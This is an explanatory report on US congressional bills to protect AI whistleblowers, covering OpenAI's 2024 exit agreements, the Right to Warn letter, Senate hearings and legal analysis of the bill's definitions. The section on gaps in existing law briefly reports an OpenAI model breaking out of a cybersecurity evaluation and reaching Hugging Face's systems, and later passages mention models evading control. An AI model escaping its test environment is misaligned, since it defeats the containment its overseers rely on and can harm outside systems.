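# Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Bills in the United States Congress

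## What a federal AI whistleblower law would add

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid employers to punish people who report dangers from AI, AI-related breaches of federal law, or weak security around the most advanced AI systems. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, and the House of Representatives has a matching bill. Neither chamber has passed it. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, filed nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A House draft of the Great American AI Act, a much broader AI law, contains its own whistleblower provisions. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) supports the 2025 bill, calls for strengthening it, and says it would give AI employees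 the first federal whistleblower protections drafted specifically for them.

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organization to someone who can act on it. Senator Chuck Grassley describes the term more loosely in *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, published by his office, where he says anybody can be a whistleblower, though most of those he deals with work in government. In nearly every American state, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a contract or statute forbids it. Whistleblower statutes prohibit retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise treating someone worse for making a report that the law protects.

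Some laws also pay whistleblowers a share of the money that the government recovers. These payments can greatly help enforcement. Luskin reports in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblower tips account for around 70%, or nearly $53 billion, of the civil fraud money that the Justice Department recovered between 1987 and 2023. The 2025 bill offers no awards. Luskin notes that Congress typically grants them when it passes overarching standards for an industry, and it has passed none for AI. The bill does offer protection from retaliation, but how much this would add depends on how much protection AI workers already have.

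### The gap in existing law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for the private sector. Congress has instead legislated field by field. Luskin's examples include laws covering nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Congress has often acted after a scandal. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Each statute protects workers in one field or reports of one kind of wrongdoing, so a person whose case fits none of them may have no protection.

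Suppose an engineer at a private AI company concludes, before a planned test, that the model could break out of its isolated environment and attack outside computers. No law forbids the test. Her managers dismiss the concern, so she writes to a federal agency, and a week later the company fires her. In 2026 an OpenAI model did break out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues build a similar hypothetical on that incident and find it unclear whether current law would protect the employee.

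The statutes bear them out. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 has the right standard, since it protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even where nobody has broken a law, but it covers only government employees. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people at publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, and she has not reported any. Dodd-Frank would help if the company had violated securities law, for example by misleading investors about its technology. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal provision that carries up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense, but in her case there is no offense.

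The closest existing law is probably 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which protects employees of federal contractors and grantees who report certain subjects, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer could argue that it covers her if her employer holds federal contracts, but not if the company receives no federal money.

State law partly fills this gap. Most state statutes protect only reports of legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some safety warnings from AI workers, but only above a "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Whether the engineer's warning would qualify depends on how much harm she could reasonably foresee from an escaped model, which is hard to establish for an event that has not happened.

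An AI worker who reports securities fraud or another violation covered by an existing statute may already have a claim. The 2025 bill would matter most to someone who reports a serious danger that no statute yet prohibits. It would apply the danger standard from the law for federal employees, with some added wording, to private companies. It would also protect reports of any AI-related breach of federal law.

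### The parts of an anti-retaliation statute

Every law of this type has to settle the same handful of matters, and a claim can fail on any one of them.

A person outside a whistleblower statute's definition has no case, however serious the warning or blatant the reprisal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to disputes over who was covered. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote its whistleblower section, objected in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law that year to cover subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. As Gitau and colleagues point out, AI developers rely on outside evaluators to test their models, so the same dispute could easily recur.

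The statute must then define what a person may report. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of its subject and its recipient. Some statutes shield only reports of illegal conduct, while others also shield reports of danger, and the engineer's case depends on that difference. A related choice is whether to protect a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong. A reasonable-belief standard protects her if her belief was reasonable when she spoke. This matters a lot for AI because specialists with the same test results may disagree about what a model could do.

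Protection can also depend on who receives the report, and few statutes cover reports to supervisors, regulators, members of Congress and the press alike. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The employee lost because he had reported to his own senior management, as many companies ask their staff to do, but not to the commission.

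Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because employers rarely admit to retaliating and can usually offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, only weeks after she had opposed the release of a product and warned about risks to children. OpenAI said it had not dismissed her over these objections, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell from these facts who is right. A statute therefore has to specify how strong the link between the report and the dismissal must be. Under a demanding test, the link is established only if the employer would have kept the worker if the worker had not made the report. Under the contributing-factor test, which the 2025 bill adopts, the report need only have played some part in the decision.

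A federal law would also set where a worker files a claim and by when. A claim may start at a government agency, in court, or at an agency with a later right to move to court. The 2025 bill uses the last of these. A worker who learns of the law a year after losing her job may find that the filing deadline has passed.

Remedies determine whether a claim is worth bringing and whether the law deters anyone. The usual remedies are reinstatement, back pay and damages. AI staff may lose more in equity than in wages. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Gitau and colleagues consider it unsettled how far back pay and damages cover shares, particularly unvested ones.

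Finally, a waiver ban voids contract terms to the extent that they sign away a worker's rights under the statute. An employer may ask for silence in a severance contract, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements until 2024, or require that all disputes go to private arbitration. Such terms can discourage people from approaching the government at all, which *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, gives as the reason for the legislation.

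### How the proposals move through Congress

A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when both chambers override a veto. To save time, supporters often introduce identical texts, called companion bills, in both chambers. The Senate version of the 2025 bill is S. 1792. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792*, a page on a legislative tracking site, lists its House companion as H.R. 3460. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, named California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as the leaders of the House version.

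A new bill normally goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text and send it to the full chamber. Most bills go no further because the committee does not act on them. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), according to its title page. HELP's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, controls the timetable, not Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee. Twenty-two organizations wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026, fourteen months after the bill was introduced, another tracking page, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill as in committee and linked no hearing or other committee activity to it.

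Sponsors of a stalled bill can try to attach its text to legislation that Congress is under strong pressure to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The NDAA can include provisions that have little to do with defense. The fiscal year 2026 version included survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Grassley and Coons tried this route on 24 June 2026 with Senate Amendment 6115, one of more than 200 amendments in that day's Congressional Record (2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which here implies no judgment on the merits and means that the amendment is on file and a senator may call it up if the defense bill comes to the floor.

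The defense bill then stalled in the Senate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in September that the House had passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, but a 50–46 Senate vote had failed to bring that chamber's version to the floor. The two chambers normally settle their differences in a conference, a negotiation over one final text. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with a Senate text that had come only from committee. Filing an amendment does not put it into either text, so the whistleblower provisions were not guaranteed a place in the negotiation.

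The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. It began as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. A draft has no bill number, and no chamber can vote on it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) identifies its leaders as Obernolte, who also leads the House companion to the 2025 bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Whistleblower protection is a small part of the package. Headlines focused on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. Supporters of the whistleblower provisions would have to accept or renegotiate the rest of the package.

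Any of these bills that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it with a new number and a new committee referral. Few AI bills have become law in this Congress. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on 3 August, has one entry under enacted legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

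Two other bills concern whistleblowers in general and would cover some AI workers. One works through the Federal Trade Commission and the other through federal contracting. The proposals written specifically for AI are as follows.

| Proposal | Date | Chamber | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 | 15 May 2025 | Senate | Still in the HELP Committee in July 2026 |
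| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460 | May 2025 | House | Introduced as the companion to S. 1792 |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | House | Still a draft in August 2026 |
| Senate Amendment 6115 to the defense bill, S. 4784 | 24 June 2026 | Senate | On the table since 24 June 2026; S. 4784 had not reached the floor by mid-September |

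## The 2024 OpenAI exit agreements and the road to a bill

The sponsors of the 2025 bill blamed the contracts that AI companies ask staff to sign. Those that had drawn Congress's attention came from OpenAI, which until May 2024 asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned.

### How the exit agreements worked

Startups often pay staff partly in equity, which can become worth far more than their salary. Once equity vests, usually after a set period of work, employees own it even if they leave. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published in Vox on 17 May 2024, revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they declined to sign an exit agreement, or signed it and later broke its terms. The agreement restricted what they could disclose and barred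 them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives.

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) protects information, such as the design of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement also restricts opinion, so a former engineer could break it by telling a reporter that OpenAI neglects safety, even if she revealed no secret. Piper notes that NDAs are common in Silicon Valley but that putting vested equity at risk is not. OpenAI's agreement also barred signers from acknowledging that it existed, so they could not warn their colleagues about it or explain their silence to reporters.

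Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign, had worked in OpenAI's governance division and resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human. He estimated that the nearly $2 million in equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticize OpenAI but not to disclose everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

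### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI answered Piper only after her article appeared. A spokesperson said that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources took this as a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality." The promise covered people who refused to sign, but not those who had signed and might later speak out.

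The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on canceling equity. He wrote that the company had never used it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* discusses this apology alongside a second Vox article, based on leaked company papers. According to Gizmodo, Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the equity provisions, and some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign the exit documents.

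Altman's signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause. In an April 2025 court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov alleged that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

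On 23 May, six days after Piper's article, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message, in which the company said it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo would therefore keep his equity. OpenAI also said it would drop the non-disparagement language from future exit papers and release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual," meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. With this exception, OpenAI had released most but not all of its former staff. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused.

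### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent computer scientists, endorsed the letter.

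The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law does not solve this, in their view, because it concentrates on illegal activity and many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

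1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
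4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, which would have to tolerate the release of some of its confidential information. But the signatories claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only until an adequate anonymous process existed. After that, they accepted that staff should use the process first.

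Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. In the press coverage that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might explain why they gave so little detail. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record.

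Microsoft later reversed its denial of Kokotajlo's complaint, according to Warren and Trahan (2024), a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate hearing that September that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. She described a breach of an internal process, not of any law, so a worker who reported it would have been in the position the signatories complained about.

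### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers instead argued that the agreements were already illegal. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors, and their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the commission's chair on 1 July 2024. The letter relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). OpenAI was privately held, but the SEC's rules apply to private companies as well as publicly traded ones, according to Whistleblower Network News.

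Kohn's firm, KKC, set out the allegations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It said that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Asking for consent would identify a worker to the employer she wanted to report. The firm also objected that OpenAI treated the agreements as confidential and made employees waive the financial awards Congress had created for whistleblowers. It wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, make it notify past and current staff of their rights, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy.

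OpenAI had by then withdrawn most of the non-disparagement terms, and its spokesperson pointed to those changes in reply. Kohn argued that the SEC should act anyway. He cited the engineering company KBR, which the SEC sanctioned in 2015 over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording and contact the people who had signed it.

If the allegations were correct, part of OpenAI's conduct was illegal under existing law. But the SEC rule covers reports of securities violations, not warnings that are only about a dangerous model.

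### Congress questions the company

Whistleblowers gave Kohn's letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press. Grassley said that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a chilling effect and that its nondisclosure agreements had to change, according to the AP report, which ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

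Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked OpenAI to give up the power to exclude critics from tender offers, the private events at which employees of a company with no public stock can sell their shares. A critic excluded from these sales may be unable to turn her equity into cash, so OpenAI could penalize someone for speaking while still keeping its promise never to cancel vested equity.

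Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual (NDTV, 2024), which had also been its position on 23 May. Warren and Trahan recount that he also described an employee handbook that prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency, and an anonymous "Integrity Line" that OpenAI had introduced in March 2024, before the exit agreements became public. He added that the company had sent staff another message about the voided terms in July and updated its documents.

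Grassley's own letter followed on 1 August. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records in two conversations in July. Grassley (2024) now requested answers by 15 August to three sets of questions:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could it supply the new versions?
- How many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI let them?
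- How many SEC investigations had the company faced over the same period, and how had they ended?

The question about employees' requests was a way to check the allegation that staff needed permission to contact the government. An OpenAI spokesperson said that company policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May. Grassley's spokesperson said the company had not yet provided the documents his staff had asked for, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald (2024).

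A week later Warren and Trahan asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. The question mattered because a company can usually rewrite its handbook at any time, and an employee who has signed a strict contract may not want to risk her savings by relying on a more generous policy. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received and whether OpenAI had penalized anyone who used it. They said they needed the answers to judge whether Congress should intervene.

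### Former insiders testify

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard four witnesses who had worked at AI companies or helped oversee them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists them as Toner, William Saunders of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

Saunders had signed the Right to Warn letter and attached it to his statement. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said that for long periods at OpenAI he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He asked Congress to make it safe and easy for insiders to report problems by giving them a clear point of contact and legal protection. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) recommended whistleblower protection as one of several basic measures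 and called for clear legal channels for safety concerns "not covered by existing whistleblower law."

The hearing also showed how confidentiality obligations can limit what legislators learn. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records Senator Josh Hawley asking Toner about inaccurate information that Altman had allegedly given OpenAI's board about safety. She agreed to elaborate only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and relied largely on incidents that the press had already reported. Whistleblower protection was a minor subject at the hearing, and senators spent much of their time on licensing, watermarks for AI-generated content and election deepfakes.

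### From the hearing to the bill

Grassley introduced the 2025 bill eight months after the hearing. Four of his five cosponsors had taken part in the 2024 letter or hearing. Schatz had led the five senators' letter, Hawley was the senior Republican on the subcommittee, Amy Klobuchar questioned its witnesses, and Marsha Blackburn attended. The fifth cosponsor, Chris Coons, sits on the full Judiciary Committee.

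The sponsors' stated reasons for the bill also relate to the OpenAI affair. Senator Chris Coons's office blamed restrictive severance agreements and NDAs in its announcement. Coons added that he had long worried about how much more technology companies know about the harms of their products than regulators and researchers do. Senator Chuck Grassley said that whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry. In a later interview published by his office, he said that AI whistleblowers had come to him wanting to expose things that were not right. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited Grassley's 2024 letter to Altman as background when it publicized support for the bill. Kohn also endorsed the bill as chairman of the National Whistleblower Center.

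The bill probably had other causes besides the OpenAI affair. Grassley wrote in his letter to Altman that he had been warning about restrictive NDAs for over a decade, mostly in connection with federal agencies. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that Representative Jay Obernolte defended the House companion on national security grounds. Senator Ed Markey had also included some whistleblower protections in his AI Civil Rights Act in the fall of 2024, though that bill died in committee. The OpenAI affair gave Grassley a prominent example of a problem he already wanted to solve, and it seems to have shaped what he wrote.

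### What the bill answers and what it leaves open

Several features of the bill closely match complaints from 2024. It protects former employees, whom the exit agreements bound, and its waiver ban limits what such contracts can forbid. It covers reports of dangers that break no law, which addresses the main legal complaint in the Right to Warn letter. It also protects reports of weak security, which would include lapses like the one Saunders described.

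The bill does less to protect public criticism, which Kokotajlo refused to give up. Grassley describes it as protecting communications to Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor, and says it is not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements" or ending companies' right to confidentiality. If a departing researcher promised never to criticize a company, the waiver ban would stop the company from using that promise to block a report to Congress, but the promise could still keep her from criticizing it in a newspaper. The Right to Warn letter had asked for freedom to address the public as well.

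The ban on retaliation might not have helped Kokotajlo either. It protects people who have made a protected disclosure, but he risked losing his equity because he would not sign OpenAI's papers. He would probably have had to show that the threat was a response to some earlier report. Similarly, a former employee excluded from a tender offer would have to prove that the company excluded her because of what she had reported.

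Other requests from 2024 concerned how people report. The signatories wanted an anonymous process, and Saunders wanted a clear point of contact. The sponsors' announcement describes employment protections and remedies but mentions neither. A researcher who fears exposure more than dismissal would gain less from the bill.

Equity can also keep people quiet without any unusual contract. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after four months and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their stock vests, so he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. An employee who stays longer owns shares that may lose value if people believe her warning, and a ban on waivers would not change that.

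### Publicity did what no statute had done

OpenAI abandoned the equity threat within a week of Piper's article. No court or agency had ordered it to, and both Kohn's letter to the SEC and the first of the senators' letters came more than a month later. Sayidali and colleagues also attribute the change to media coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. Legal and political pressure may have influenced the further message and revised documents in July, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

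An opponent of new legislation could reasonably argue that publicity corrected the worst terms faster than a lawsuit would have. OpenAI says it never took equity from anyone, and an SEC rule already prohibited some of the alleged restrictions. On this view, Congress could leave the rest to the press and to researchers, who can refuse to join a company that treats its former staff badly.

The case for a law is stronger, mainly because the correction depended on unusual circumstances. Somebody had to reveal an agreement that barred its signatories from admitting it existed, and Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's wealth. OpenAI was also famous enough for its exit papers to make national news, which a small contractor that tests models would not be. Even then, the company chose which agreements to release people from and kept the exception for mutual ones. A company can change a voluntary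 policy again, and publicity does not give a dismissed worker a right to reinstatement or back pay.

The affair supports the bill's waiver ban more strongly than its provisions for reinstatement and damages. If, as OpenAI says, the company never carried out its threat, the harm came from people staying silent because they believed it might. Reinstatement and damages compensate a worker after her employer has punished her. The waiver ban matters more to someone still deciding whether to speak, provided she knows about it and trusts it enough to risk her equity.

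## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: what may be reported, and to whom

The 2025 bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." Section 2 defines both terms, and section 3(a) lists who may receive a report.

### Weak security around the newest models

An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could allow a person to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers a company adjusts during training, which determine how the model responds. Someone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Under the U.S. Senate text, the lapse only has to make theft possible, so an employee need not wait for a theft to occur, prove that the stolen model would be dangerous, or show that her managers ignored a warning.

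The word "emerging" narrows the definition a good deal. A system qualifies only if its performance, complexity or autonomy was comparable to the state of the art, or better, at the time of the vulnerability, regardless of when the vulnerability is reported. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in the world when William Saunders and his fellow engineers at OpenAI could have stolen it, so the definition would cover a report of that lapse even if he made it years later. A report that OpenAI now stores old copies of GPT-4 carelessly would probably not be covered, because newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

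This restriction makes sense if the aim is to stop a foreign rival from catching up, since the newest models would help that rival most. It makes less sense for preventing harm, because an older model that can help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear. A worker who found such a model poorly secured would have to rely on the bill's protection for reports of danger, which sets more conditions. The bill also does not specify who decides what is state of the art, though the word "comparable" leaves some room for a model slightly behind the leaders.

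The definition covers only acquisition, so it would not cover an intruder who altered a model without copying it. It also would not cover a model that escaped its test environment, unless the escape could let someone acquire it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, read the definition as covering "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights. That reading may be too broad, because the bill defines emerging technology as an "artificial system," and notes that describe a new training method are not obviously a system.

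### Violations of federal law

An "AI violation" includes any violation of a federal law or regulation that relates to, or occurs during, the development, deployment or use of AI. The violation need not be serious or involve safety. If a retailer's AI scheduling software leaves staff without overtime pay that federal law requires, an employee who reports this has reported an AI violation.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warned in June 2025 that the bill would apply to "just about any AI system" and could cover every employer that uses AI tools, not only developers. The firm expects complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards that an employee considers inadequate and "other subjective concerns."

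The firm is right about the bill's reach. As AI spreads through ordinary office work, a growing share of all federal violations will occur while somebody is using it, and the bill could gradually become something close to a general whistleblower law for the private sector. The worry about subjective complaints is weaker. An employee who merely dislikes an algorithm would have to point to a federal law that she reasonably believes it breaks, or to a substantial and specific danger. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill imposes no affirmative duties, so a company complies by not retaliating. The company could still have to pay to defend itself against weak claims, and Fisher Phillips advises employers to preserve internal reports, emails and Slack messages. Congress could narrow the bill without much loss by requiring that the AI contribute to the violation.

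The definition does not include violations of state law, although states have moved faster than Congress on AI. Gitau and colleagues point to laws and bills in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, and note that the federal bill would not protect a researcher who reports a breach of California's SB 53. They propose including violations of any state law that relates to AI. There is a precedent in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who report a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation" without distinguishing between federal and state law.

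There are decent reasons to leave state law out. If the bill covered it, the Labor Department and the federal courts would have to interpret AI statutes that state courts have barely begun to interpret themselves. Gitau and colleagues concede that their proposal brings doctrinal complications. Congress is also considering whether to displace some of these statutes. States can also protect their own workers. California already forbids retaliation against employees who report a breach of any law, including SB 53, to a government agency or within the company.

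But California's protection applies only to employees whose contracts come under California law, and not to contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer in Texas who works for a Californian developer might therefore have no protection under California law if she reports that it broke SB 53. The proposal would help her and the contractors most, and it seems worth the complications.

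Luskin wants the bill to also protect reports that a company has breached its own safety protocols. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024, which employees reported to the press. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. That incentive would be weaker under Luskin's proposal, which keeps the bill's other protections, but a company could still reduce its exposure by promising less. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the federal bill protected reports of state AI law violations, it would also cover many broken safety promises.

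### Dangers that break no law

An AI violation need not be illegal. The term also covers a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI may pose to national security or public health or safety. The National Whistleblower Center considers this provision particularly significant because a new technology can create serious risks before lawmakers have had a chance to address them. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with file sharing. Napster's legality was uncertain when it started in 1999, and by the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology. The Supreme Court did not rule on those services until 2005.

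The bill adds national security to the standard in the law for federal employees. The seriousness and likelihood of a risk both matter under existing laws of this kind, according to Bullock and Arnold. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe, but Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms will go unprotected. A researcher who believes that AI may one day escape human control probably needs to report something more concrete, such as a particular model, a test result and an account of what could go wrong.

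California's threshold for protection is much higher. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) protects warnings about danger only if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A chatbot that worsened its users' mental illness one person at a time would rarely meet this threshold, though it could meet the federal one.

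Section 3(a) applies the reasonable-belief standard to both vulnerabilities and violations, so a whistleblower can be mistaken and still be protected. A sincere belief without a reasonable basis would not qualify, although Luskin describes the standard as good faith. California law uses both standards. Safety staff at large developers may use an anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but they have a retaliation claim only if they also had reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the California section.

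### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The most contested words in the bill require a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The law for federal employees protects reports of the danger itself, as do the federal railroad safety law, which covers hazardous conditions, and an Illinois statute that Bullock and Arnold cite. Gitau and colleagues say the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and they want Congress to delete it.

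Gitau and colleagues argue that a worker would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the employer had not responded to it appropriately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and courts might need years to work out what counts as one. Until then, an employer could cite any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, to argue that the worker had no protection. Its defense would depend on the same conduct the worker was complaining about. Gitau and colleagues allow that the wording may have been a benign drafting choice.

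The best argument for the phrase is that it reserves protection for cases in which somebody has neglected a danger. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, so a careful company will have many alarming results on file that its staff are already dealing with. Without the phrase, an employee could take such a result to any agency or member of Congress on the day of the test, perhaps with confidential technical details, and the company could not discipline her. The phrase also gives companies a reason to deal with warnings promptly and record what they did. Congress wrote the older standard for government agencies, which do not have competitors who would profit from a leak.

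The phrase matters less than it seems to because the bill has other limits on which reports it protects. If a company has brought a danger under control, the danger may no longer be substantial, and a report about it would then not be protected. The bill also protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, so it would not shield someone who gave the test results to a competitor.

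Gitau and colleagues overstate the burden, however. Because the bill protects reasonable beliefs, the worker would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that she had good reason to think so. A fix the company kept from her should not defeat her claim. Her case would be harder if her manager had told her that the team had reviewed the problem and added a filter. She would then have to explain why it was reasonable to think the filter was insufficient, and both sides would probably call experts.

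A more basic problem is that the bill, read literally, would not protect an employee who first tells the company about a danger. Suppose a researcher discovers a danger and her supervisor fires her as soon as she reports it. She did what a careful employer would want, but the company had not yet failed to respond, because it had only just learned of the danger. A court might still protect her by reading the bill generously, since it covers information "regarding" an AI violation, but she should not have to depend on that reading.

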